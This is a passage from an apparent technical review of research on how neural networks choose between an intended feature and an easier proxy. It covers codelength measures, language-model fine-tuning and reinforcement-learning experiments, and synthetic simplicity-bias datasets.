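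Extra pretraining might therefore have made the linguistic features easier to learn even after the control scores stopped rising. A model with 100 million words of pretraining might need thousands of sentences to learn to detect irregular verbs, while RoBERTa-base might need only a few dozen. Both would pass the control, but in an ambiguous task the first model would learn to detect title case long before it learned to detect irregular verbs. The inoculation results fit this explanation too, since a model should need less evidence against the proxy if the intended feature is easier to learn. Measuring the codelength of each feature at each stage of pretraining would help separate the two explanations.

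The results also varied a great deal between surface features. Most models chose the linguistic feature over sentence length even without inoculation, but strongly preferred title case to linguistic features. This could be a real difference in preference, or title case could be easier to detect, since it is visible in nearly every word, whereas a model has to count to detect length. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran MSGS on models pretrained with and without a text-retrieval system, describes length as the hardest surface feature to detect and irregular verbs as the easiest linguistic one. But this ranking seems to be based on the bias scores, which would assume that models choose whatever is easiest to detect.

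*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) also provides some evidence from a larger model. It reports on a contest to pretrain language models on no more text than a child might encounter. The organisers used part of MSGS as a hidden test, and also ran it on Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 averaged 0.26, hardly more than RoBERTa-base's 0.24. ELC-BERT, a contest entry limited to 100 million words, reached 0.47.

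The contest's version of MSGS included single-feature controls, on which a good model scores close to 1. These averages probably include the controls, in which case they don't measure preference alone, and the scores on the ambiguous tasks were lower and may have been negative. The organisers also removed examples containing rare words, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Warstadt and colleagues. Still, the results give little reason to think that a much larger model will favour linguistic features simply because it was trained on more text.

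### Measuring both features before fine-tuning

Lovering and colleagues started from a puzzle about the language model BERT. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had found that BERT, after being fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another, would infer "the judge followed the lawyer" from "the lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences contain the same words. About 10% of the training examples with such overlap contradicted this shortcut. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. BERT had apparently used an unreliable feature even though a reliable one was available.

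They hypothesized that such choices depend on how easily the model can extract the intended feature compared with the proxy, and on how much evidence the training data contain against the proxy. They measured the first by the relative codelength, MDL(s)/MDL(t), and the second by the proxy-only rate.

To measure the two codelengths separately, they chose training examples in which only one feature varies:

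- For MDL(s), a classifier learns to separate proxy-only examples from examples with neither feature. The intended feature is always absent, so it can't help.
- For MDL(t), a classifier learns to separate target-only examples from examples with neither feature. Where target-only sentences are hard to construct, it separates examples with both features from proxy-only ones, so the proxy is always present.

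For the robot, this would mean telling green doors from white ones when none has a mark, and telling marked doors from unmarked ones when all are green.

The classifier is the model with a small output layer added, and training can change all of its parameters. The codelength therefore reflects how quickly this model learns the feature in fine-tuning. But the measurement is also very similar to the behaviour it is supposed to predict, since both come from fine-tuning the same model on closely related sentences.

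They first tried the method on a small network with no pretraining, an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature varied:

| Intended feature | MDL(s), thousands of bits | MDL(t), thousands of bits | Relative codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | about 1.26 |
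| It begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| It contains two equal neighbours | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The training set had 200,000 sequences. When the intended feature was "contains 1", the network made no errors on any of the four kinds of test example once proxy-only sequences made up 0.1% of the training set. When the network had to compare the first number with the last, it failed even if a large share of the training examples contradicted the proxy.

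The last two codelengths are longer than the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels without any model. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks. The ratios clearly show that these features were far harder to learn than the proxy, but they are weak evidence of how much harder one feature was than another.

### How much evidence a model needs

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The intended feature was always a rule of English grammar:

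- *Subject-verb agreement.* "The girls are playing" is correct and "the girls is playing" is not.
- *Negative polarity items.* Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, so "no girl ever played" is correct and "a girl ever played" is not.
- *Filler-gap dependencies.* A verb can lack its object in "I know what you recognized" but not in "I know that you recognized".

The proxies were simpler properties that correlated with grammaticality in the training data, such as sentence length, the tense of the verb, or the presence of certain words. In one pair, every grammatical training sentence contained a negation word such as "no" or "not". Variations on these templates produced 20 pairs, each with an intended feature and a proxy.

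The researchers trained each model on sets of 2,000 sentences, with proxy-only rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model achieved an F-score above 0.99. The F-score accounts for both missed positives and false positives and has a maximum of 1. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this lowest rate and relative codelength. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with a higher relative codelength always needed a lower rate.

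| Model | Relative codelength | Intended feature's codelength alone | Proxy's codelength alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

In general, the easier the intended feature was relative to the proxy, the less evidence the models needed before they classified nearly everything correctly. When the intended feature was much easier, they reached this accuracy even at a proxy-only rate of zero. Relative codelength predicted the required rate better than either feature's codelength alone, although for RoBERTa the proxy's codelength did almost as well.

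BERT and T5 learned the intended feature with more than 99% accuracy in all 20 pairs when trained on it in isolation, so an inability to learn it doesn't explain their results. The LSTM reached that accuracy for only 11 pairs, which may be why its results are less clear. T5 generally needed more evidence than the other pretrained models, but Lovering and colleagues caution against reading much into this because they gave T5 a classification layer, whereas it was pretrained to answer in text.

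The strength of the relationship depends on how the researchers measure it. When they replaced codelength with the area under the validation loss curve, a closely related measure of learning speed, the correlation strengthened to −0.81 for T5, weakened to −0.64 for BERT, and disappeared for the LSTM. In an online summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues instead correlate relative codelength with the average test F-score, where a positive correlation supports their hypothesis. GPT-2's correlation is much stronger by this measure, at 0.73, and BERT's is 0.79. The direction is the same for every pretrained model, so the general conclusion looks sound, but the ranking of the models is unreliable.

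The design also limits what the correlations can show. The 20 pairs share only three grammatical phenomena, so they are not 20 independent cases, and the required rate can take only seven values. The natural-language tests had no target-only sentences because these were difficult to construct, so a model that accepted a sentence only if it was grammatical and had the proxy would have passed.

Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. The pairs differ in many ways besides relative codelength. For example, sentence length and the word "no" are both proxies, but they differ in where they appear, how many words they involve and how often something similar appeared in pretraining. Any of these differences might influence both a proxy's codelength and which feature the model uses. The researchers suggest that causation could be tested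 by training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing sentences, to make a grammatical feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning it on the same ambiguous data. If the model then needed less evidence against the same proxy, the case that extractability is a cause would be much more convincing.

They nevertheless interpret a probe's codelength as a measure of the pretrained model's inductive bias. This use of "inductive bias" differs from its use to mean a preference that remains after difficulty is matched.

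### The same test with reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues trained the model on correct labels. Cruz and colleagues wanted to know whether extractability matters in the same way when a model learns from rewards, as many chatbots do in the later stages of training.

The researchers gave GPT-2 the first 16 tokens of film reviews and had it continue each one for 48 tokens. The intended feature of the prompt determined which of two goals the model should pursue. The model earned reward for positive text if the feature was present and for negative text if it was absent. A separate language model judged how positive the text was, and the researchers rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They trained GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model's behaviour.

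They added the features to the start of the prompts and averaged each codelength over five runs:

| Intended feature | Proxy | MDL(s), bits | MDL(t), bits | Relative codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | The word "a" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
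| Dollar sign, second if both are present | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, first if both are present | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| A dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. Cruz and colleagues chose the number of spaces because they expected GPT-2 to find it practically impossible to extract. That feature's codelength was almost the same in both roles, which is some evidence that the measurement is consistent.

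At a proxy-only rate of zero, a model that followed the proxy could earn full reward in training but would earn little in the disagreement test. Average reward in that test rose with relative codelength, as the researchers had predicted. When the intended feature was the dash and the proxy was the number of spaces, GPT-2 followed the intended feature even though the training data contained no evidence against the proxy.

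The amount of evidence the model needed followed the same pattern. To earn high reward on proxy-only prompts, it needed a proxy-only rate of 1% in the task with "film" and "movie", 5% in the task with ratings, and 50% in the task where it had to count spaces. With the most extractable intended features, it earned high reward on these prompts at every rate.

A model can get high reward on proxy-only prompts without having learned the intended feature. In the space-counting task with a high proxy-only rate, reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This policy earned a good deal of reward because most training prompts at that rate called for negative text. More proxy-only prompts also improved results on target-only prompts mainly in the rating task, perhaps because both of its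 features involve particular tokens in fixed positions.

Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the tuned model did not earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, since this indicated that training had not found a good policy. This is realistic, because developers also tend to discard models that training has failed to improve, but it could distort a comparison between pairs. If training failed more often when the intended feature was hard to learn, the remaining runs for those pairs would be unusually successful, and the effect of difficulty would look smaller than it was. The effect could instead look larger if runs that learned the proxy were less likely to fail.

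The researchers found similar results when they trained GPT-2 to control the toxicity of its text, using four pairs whose relative codelengths ranged from 0.29 to 3.42. They also found similar results when they used a larger version of GPT-2 for the sentiment tasks. They did not have the hardware to measure codelengths for the larger version, so they used those of the smaller one. This assumes that the features have roughly the same relative difficulty in both models.

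### Pairs close to equal difficulty

Both studies deliberately use pairs with a wide range of relative codelengths. This design works well for testing whether difficulty affects which feature a model relies on, but not for testing whether the model favors some features for reasons other than difficulty. The second test requires several pairs with a relative codelength close to 1, ideally with intended and proxy features of different kinds.

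The intended and proxy goals were closest in difficulty in a synthetic task, for which Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer on prompts of ten digits. The model earned reward for producing an increasing sequence if the prompt contained 1 and a decreasing sequence otherwise. The proxy was the presence of 2. The intended feature had a codelength of 213 bits and the proxy 214, a ratio of 1.01. The model achieved a reward above 0.9 at a proxy-only rate of 10%. When the intended feature was instead that the first and last digits were equal, the ratio was 0.29, and the model did not achieve high reward on the disagreement test at the same proxy-only rate.

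The two goals in this pair are matched in difficulty almost by construction. "Contains 1" and "contains 2" are the same rule applied to two arbitrary symbols, so an untrained network has little reason to favour either. Over many runs on fully ambiguous data, it should follow each about equally often. The success at 10% therefore shows how evidence can decide between two goals that are about equally likely to be learned, but the network had hardly any preference for the experiment to detect.

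The pair's symmetry makes it useful for checking the measurement. In the LSTM experiment by Lovering and colleagues, the same two features should also have been equally difficult, but the relative codelength was about 1.26 in one place and 1.295 in another. The two features' codelengths came from different kinds of examples. When the researchers measured the intended feature with target-only sequences, its codelength rose from 290 to 340 bits, which would lower the ratio to about 1.06. The choice of examples mattered even more for the rule about the first and last numbers, where the codelength was 398,000 bits with one kind of example and 607,000 with the other. A researcher who wants to match two features to within 10% would first have to choose which examples to use.

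The difficulty of a rule also depends on the learner and the data. The three rules about equal numbers had relative codelengths of 0.001 to 0.002 for the LSTM, but 0.29 to 0.53 for the small transformer. The LSTM had to recognise repetitions among 50,000 possible numbers and the transformer among only ten digits, so rules described in the same words differed greatly in difficulty.

Among the sentiment tasks, the ratios closest to 1 on either side are 0.65 and 1.33. GPT-2 needed some evidence against the proxy at 0.65, and Cruz and colleagues' account implies that it needed none at 1.33. These results would fit either GPT-2 adopting whichever feature was easier or a moderate preference for one kind of feature. If GPT-2 chose its preferred kind even when it was up to 20% harder than the alternative, the tipping point would move from 1 to about 0.8 or 1.2. No pair has a ratio in that range,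 so the experiments could not detect the shift. The hash and dollar signs are also very similar features, so a preference between them would be weak evidence about preferences between more meaningful goals.

### Codelength in newer and larger models

Most of these experiments use BERT, RoBERTa, T5 or GPT-2, which all date from 2020 or earlier and are very small by current standards. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that matched the codelengths of an intended feature and a proxy in a larger language model, or that repeated Lovering and colleagues' method on one. Researchers measure codelength in newer language models for other purposes. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it in assessing methods that explain which parts of a text a model relied on.

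The most developed recent work asks whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or merely brings out one it already has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start with the codelength of the training labels and subtract the number of bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

excess description length = MDL − n × L_test

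Here n is the number of training examples and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The difference represents the information the model has learned from the training data and can use on new data. Unlike surplus description length, this measure needs no target loss. Donoway and colleagues develop the theory and illustrate it with toy models. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the measure to language models of several families and sizes, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and that a single example is sometimes enough.

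Excess description length would not work as a replacement for codelength in a matched experiment, because it would give the easiest possible feature and an impossible one nearly the same score. If the robot already recognises the paint perfectly, the codelength and the final loss are both close to zero, and so is the excess. If the labels are coin tosses, encoding 1,000 of them takes about 1,000 bits, but encoding the next 1,000 with the trained model takes just as many, so the excess is again close to zero.

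The work suggests a problem with matching difficulty in larger models. If a model already has both abilities, it may need only a few bits to learn either feature, and much of the codelength may come from learning the format of the answers. Donoway and colleagues show in a toy model that learning the format adds to the codelength early in training. The added codelength would be similar for both features, so it would push the ratio of their codelengths towards 1 even if one feature was considerably harder to learn than the other.

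The closest recent design to that of Lovering and colleagues uses images. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit was the intended feature and its colour was a simpler but less reliable proxy. They estimated the total number of bits needed to describe the data with each rule:

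total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. They predict that a network will adopt the rule with the lowest total. A simple proxy wins when data are scarce, because its L is small. The intended feature takes over when N exceeds

(L_t − L_s) / (D_s − D_t)

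where t and s again stand for the intended feature and the proxy. Marty and colleagues report that their networks moved from one feature to another as the amount of data grew, along the path that the theory predicts.

The formula also helps explain why the proxy-only rate matters. On fully ambiguous data, both rules predict the labels equally well, so D_s − D_t is zero and no amount of data will make the network switch. Suppose the robot's rule for the mark takes 300 bits more to describe than its rule for the paint. With a proxy-only rate of 1%, and the remaining doors split evenly between "both" and "neither", relying on the paint requires at least 0.07 extra bits per door, and the robot should switch to the mark after about 4,200 doors. At 5%, it requires about 0.24 extra bits per door, and the robot should switch after about 1,260 doors.

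If this is right, the proxy-only rate that a model needs depends on the size of the training set and on the two features. In the LSTM experiment of Lovering and colleagues, a rate of 0.1% meant 200 contradicting examples, but in their experiments on English sentences it meant only two. The required rates in the two settings are therefore not comparable.

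## Synthetic datasets with adjustable feature difficulty

Lovering and colleagues had to use existing features of English and then measure how difficult each one was. Researchers who invent their own data can set the difficulty by making a feature fainter or its rule longer, and train a new network at each setting. But they have to decide in advance what makes a feature difficult, and equalising two features on one property can leave them very unequal on another.

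Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, provide a simple example. They generated black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Each image contained two cues, and each cue took up exactly 27 pixels. One cue was a pattern of scattered dots, which were spread evenly, bunched in the centre or bunched in the corner, depending on the class. The other was a set of three small symbols in random places, and the class depended on how many were plus signs and how many were crosses. These are the accuracies of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, in per cent:

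| Training images | Test: both cues | Test: symbols only | Test: pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5 | 33.3 | 96.2 |
| Symbols only | 67.9 | 100 | 38.7 |
| Pattern only | 79.2 | 33.5 | 99.3 |

Guessing would give about 33%, so the network trained on both cues had learned nothing useful about the symbols. Yet the symbols were a slightly better cue than the pattern, since a network trained on them alone made no mistakes. Although the two cues had the same number of pixels, the symbols were harder to learn. Networks needed an average of 849 epochs, or passes through the training data, to learn the symbols and 95 to learn the pattern.

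Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a pattern from the wrong class. The network trained on consistent images classified about 76% of this mixed set correctly, almost exactly the 77% of images that had a correct pattern, so it was following the pattern when the cues disagreed. A network trained on the mixed set used both cues, scoring 85% on symbols alone and 77% on patterns alone.

### Counting the pieces of a boundary

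The symbols turned out to be harder, but the design did not specify how much harder they should be. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact definition of difficulty that does not depend on training a network first. (Its first author is not the Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*.) It defines a feature's difficulty as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that feature alone.

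Each of their features is a single number:

- In a *linear* feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1. A single threshold at zero separates them.
- In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes occupy k alternating bands. A 5-slab feature needs four thresholds and a 7-slab feature needs six.
- In a *noisy linear* feature, some of the examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class, so the feature cannot classify them reliably.

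In the delivery robot example, if the paint were a linear feature, the robot should enter whenever the shade was greener than some threshold. If the mark were a 5-slab feature, the door would be divided by height into five bands, and the robot should enter when the mark was in the lowest, middle or highest band and pass by when it was in either of the other two.

In one dataset, every example consisted of one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and in another, one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. Each feature perfectly predicted the label on its own. To find out which features a network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value from another randomly chosen example. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their connection with the label.

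The networks used only the simplest feature. When the researchers randomised it, the networks' ability to rank one class above the other fell from perfect to chance. When they randomised all the other features together, that ability did not change. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even when a fully connected network had 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks could learn the complex features too, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the researchers removed the simplest feature.

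The networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues combined 7-slab features, which always predicted the label, with a noisy linear feature that was right 95% of the time. Networks trained on the 7-slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy, but adding the noisy feature reduced this to about 95%. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not help. The networks classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, so they must have memorised many of the examples where the noisy feature was wrong instead of learning a rule that covered them all.

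This is strong evidence that networks can favour a feature that is easier to learn over one that is more reliable. But features with different numbers of pieces also differ in other ways. The two classes of a linear feature have different averages, whereas those of a symmetric 5-slab feature have the same average, so a network that starts by fitting a simple upward or downward trend can fit one only to the linear feature. Comparing 5-slab with 7-slab features avoids this problem, but if both cover the same range, the 7-slab feature has narrower bands, so the network also has to make finer distinctions. The number of pieces also only ranks features by difficulty, so a feature with six thresholds is not necessarily 1.5 times as hard to learn as one with four.

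### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. In their MNIST-CIFAR dataset, the top half of each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST and the bottom half is a photograph from CIFAR-10. A 0 always appears above a car and a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomising the photographs did not change their answers.

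The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone. But the digit led to almost no errors, so minimizing error alone would also have led GoogLeNet to rely on the digit. Digits and photographs also differ in colour, background, variety and much else, and the dataset offers no way to vary these one at a time.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the difficulty of the top half of the image. Above the cars and trucks they placed one of three pairs of classes, in increasing order of difficulty: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and pictures of dresses and coats. The top half agreed with the label in 95% of training images. In networks trained from random weights, the harder the top half was to classify, the less it damaged final performance on the photographs. Networks pretrained on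 a large collection of photographs were much less affected by the top half, whatever its difficulty, probably because they could already recognise vehicles fairly well.

Two works from 2026 reuse the original dataset. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) confirms the result under ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 48.05% when the researchers randomised the digits and stayed at 99.85% when they randomised the photographs. A training penalty that encourages simpler functions made almost no difference.

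Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that networks can learn from the photographs after all, if training stops them from reusing what they learned first. His method works in rounds:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Find the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly, known as their top singular vectors. Yunis assumes that these carry the features the network relies on most.
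3. Train again, removing from each update any component that lies along those directions.
4. Add the new network's strongest directions to the list and repeat.

Yunis found that probes could extract much more information about the photographs from the middle layers of later-round networks than from those of earlier-round networks. The method did not work on larger image classifiers, so he had to use a different method for them.

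These results show that a network can learn the photograph even when an easy digit is present. They do not contradict the results of Shah and colleagues, who described what standard training does. Yunis's method blocks the directions that a network would normally use for the digit, so it may work by making the digit harder to learn. If so, it changes the relative difficulty of the two halves, and networks may still rely on whichever half is easier.

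### Setting reliability and availability separately

A noisy linear feature is simpler and less reliable than a slab feature, and the researchers had only one form of it. Hermann and colleagues built a dataset generator that lets the experimenter adjust each feature's predictivity and availability independently.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One, z_s, is the proxy, which they call the shortcut feature. The other, z_c, is the intended or "core" feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of yμ, so positive examples tend to have positive values and negative examples negative ones. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and the experimenter sets it by choosing μ:

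ρ_i = Pr(y = sign(z_i))

μ_i = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ_i − 1)

Here i stands for s or c, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

The network never receives z_s or z_c directly. The generator embeds each of them in a list of 100 numbers and adds the two lists together:

e_i = α_i w_i z_i

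x = e′_s + e′_c

In the first equation, w_i is a random unit vector and α_i is the *amplification*, which scales the feature's contribution to the input. The generator then turns e_i into e′_i by passing it through η_i layers of a random network, where η_i is the *nesting*. If η_i is zero, e′_i equals e_i, and as η_i increases, a network has to undo a more complicated transformation to recover the feature.

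Amplification does not change how much information a feature carries. If the proxy is 64 times as strong as the core feature, a network could compensate by giving the core feature a weight 64 times as large. Nesting, by contrast, changes the computation the network has to learn.

Both features are noisy, so even an ideal classifier should use both of them to some extent. To allow for this, Hermann and colleagues measure a network's reliance on the proxy and subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier. They present the network with n = 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, arranged in an even grid, and calculate

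reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ_j sign(z_s,j)| − |Σ ŷ_j sign(z_c,j)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

where ŷ_j is the network's answer to the jth combination, coded as 1 or 0. A network that follows only the proxy has a reliance of 1, one that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1, and one that follows both equally has a reliance of 0.

A network's reliance on each feature has to be compared with the optimal classifier's because the right amount depends on the data. In most of the experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With that correlation, the optimal classifier weights them equally if both have a predictivity of 0.9, but gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the proxy if the proxy's predictivity falls to 0.85. A network that still weighted them equally would look unbiased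 from its reliance alone, but it would have a positive shortcut bias.

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the one with the higher amplification. When the proxy's amplification was sufficiently higher, the network relied more on the proxy even though it was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

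They then varied the network and kept the data the same, using a proxy that was 64 times as strong as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. In other tests, networks with only linear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. The researchers also explain this difference mathematically. Finally, they gave both features the same amplification but nested the core feature more deeply, and networks preferred the less nested proxy.

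These experiments nearly isolate the effect of difficulty because the two features, like "contains 1" and "contains 2", are of the same kind and differ only in their random directions once their settings are equal. They measure how strongly networks respond to a difference in difficulty that the experimenter sets. Because both features are of the same kind, the experiments cannot show whether networks favour some kinds of features over others, such as colour or shape.

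It also doesn't show how a change in one setting compares in difficulty with a change in another. To match a faint, unnested proxy with a strong core feature under three layers of nesting, a researcher would still have to compare their codelengths to find out how faint the proxy should be.

### Rules of adjustable length

Qiu and colleagues adjust a feature's difficulty by changing the rule that defines it. Their inputs are lists of bits, each +1 or −1. The core feature depends on some of the bits, the spurious feature depends on others, and the rest are noise. The label always follows the core feature. Both features use the same type of rule, and the researchers vary each rule's *degree*, the number of bits it uses.

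One type of rule is *parity*, which multiplies the bits together. The delivery robot's three-digit plate is an example. If an even digit counts as +1 and an odd digit as −1, their product is +1 exactly when the digits add up to an even number, which is when the robot should enter. So the plate is a parity of degree 3. Suppose that each door frame also carries a two-digit number and that its parity, which has degree 2, is the proxy:

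| Plate | Plate bits | Correct action | Frame | Frame bits | Action if the robot follows the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 473 | +1, −1, −1 | enter (+1) | 59 | −1, −1 | enter (+1) |
| 427 | +1, +1, −1 | walk on (−1) | 36 | −1, +1 | walk on (−1) |
| 473 | +1, −1, −1 | enter (+1) | 45 | +1, −1 | walk on (−1) |
| 427 | +1, +1, −1 | walk on (−1) | 48 | +1, +1 | enter (+1) |

The plate and the frame agree in 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five bits. The correlation strength λ is the probability that the generator draws an example from those 16. When λ is 0.9, each of them has a probability of about 5.6%, and each of the other 16 has a probability of about 0.6%. Half of the disagreements have the proxy without the intended feature, so the proxy-only rate is 5%. Another 5% of examples have only the intended feature.

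A robot that worked out the parity of the frame would choose correctly 90% of the time, but one that looked at only one of the frame's two digits would be right only half the time, because the other digit is equally likely to be odd or even. On the plate, looking at two of the three digits doesn't help either. Parity is difficult to learn because a network that has found part of the rule does no better than one that has found none of it. The computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree.

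The other type of rule is a *staircase*, in which partial knowledge does help. It gives +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. For plate 473, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the answer is +1. With three bits, the first one alone gives the right answer 75% of the time. A network can learn the short terms first and build on them, so difficulty grows much more slowly with degree.

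### When the two features are almost equally complex

Qiu and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples. They counted the epochs until the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. As a baseline, they used data in which the two features were unrelated.

A spurious feature slowed the learning of the core feature, and simpler spurious features slowed it more. Some delay remained even when the spurious feature was almost as complex as the core feature. When the dataset was limited to 60,000 examples, the delay reduced accuracy. In this experiment, the core feature was a staircase of degree 14 and the spurious feature was a staircase of degree 10. The network's correlation with the core feature was 0.76 when the two features were unrelated and 0.56 when λ was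 0.9, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 88% to 78%.

Training time changed little until the correlation strength reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly if it had an unlimited supply of examples. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many networks never learned the core parity well, and success depended heavily on the random starting weights.

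So the same network on the same kind of data could pass or fail a disagreement test depending on when the researcher ran it. If the robot's designers tested it after it had learned the frame but before it had learned the plate, they would conclude that it had adopted the proxy, and if they waited long enough, they would conclude the opposite. Neither result would be good evidence of a lasting preference. Parity networks did go through these two stages, whereas staircase networks learned parts of both features at the same time.

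The experiments also show that measuring how long each feature takes to learn alone is not enough. Even if the two times are equal, they don't show how long the intended feature takes to learn when the other is present and already predicts most of the labels. Qiu and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the weaker learning signal from the errors that remain once the network has learned the spurious feature. They also derive this effect mathematically.

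Degree is a useful measure of difficulty only within one type of rule, because a parity of degree 10 is much harder to learn than a staircase of degree 10. A higher degree also means that more of the input is relevant, so the length of the rule and the number of bits it uses always change together. The two features are never equally predictive in these experiments, because the core feature always matches the label and the spurious feature matches it only with probability λ.

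### The same features under two training algorithms

Qiu and colleagues trained their Boolean networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, or how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. Many developers instead use Adam, which also divides each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients change much more than they would under SGD.

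Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared the two algorithms on the Boolean dataset. They used a three-layer network, a core staircase of degree 8 and a spurious feature that was just a single bit, with λ at 0.9. They compared the networks at a similar training loss, so that neither had simply fitted the training data better. To find out what each network had learned, they retrained only its last layer to predict one feature at a time and measured the correlation between its answers and that feature:

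| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Correlation with the core feature after retraining | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the spurious feature after retraining | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The SGD network mainly represented the spurious bit, and the Adam network mainly represented the core feature. The features and the correlation strength were the same for both networks, so the dataset cannot explain the difference.

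Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar difference with handwritten digits. They added a small coloured patch to each image, red for the digit 0 and green for the digits 1 and 2, and swapped the colours in the test. A network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier more often (95.5% against 84%), which suggests that it had learned a simpler rule.

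On a version of MNIST-CIFAR, networks trained with Adam relied on the digit less than those trained with SGD, but they still relied on it. The digit matched the label in 95% of the training images, and the photograph matched it in all of them. The researchers divided the test images into four groups by digit and vehicle and recorded the accuracy in the worst group, which was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Guessing would have given about 50%, so both networks still usually followed the digit in at least one of the groups where the digit and photograph disagreed. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam, which shows that both networks had already learned a good deal about the photographs that they were not using.

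Vasudeva and colleagues describe their results as showing that SGD has a stronger inductive bias towards simple features than Adam does. Another possible explanation is that the core feature is easier for a network to learn with Adam. If Adam learns a staircase of degree 8 much faster than SGD does, and both learn a single bit almost immediately, then the gap in difficulty is smaller for Adam. Training a network on the core feature alone with each algorithm would help to distinguish these explanations. Under either explanation, two features matched in difficulty using SGD may no longer match when the same network is trained with Adam.

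## Theory of why networks take the easier feature

In most of the synthetic experiments, networks relied on whichever feature was easier to learn, even when it was less reliable. Several theories explain this, but they differ in what makes a feature "easier": a larger signal in the input, a stronger gradient at the start of training, a shorter description, or a better fit with what the network learned in pretraining. The choice of theory therefore determines what an experimenter has to equalise before a remaining preference would be surprising.

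### A kernel for very wide networks

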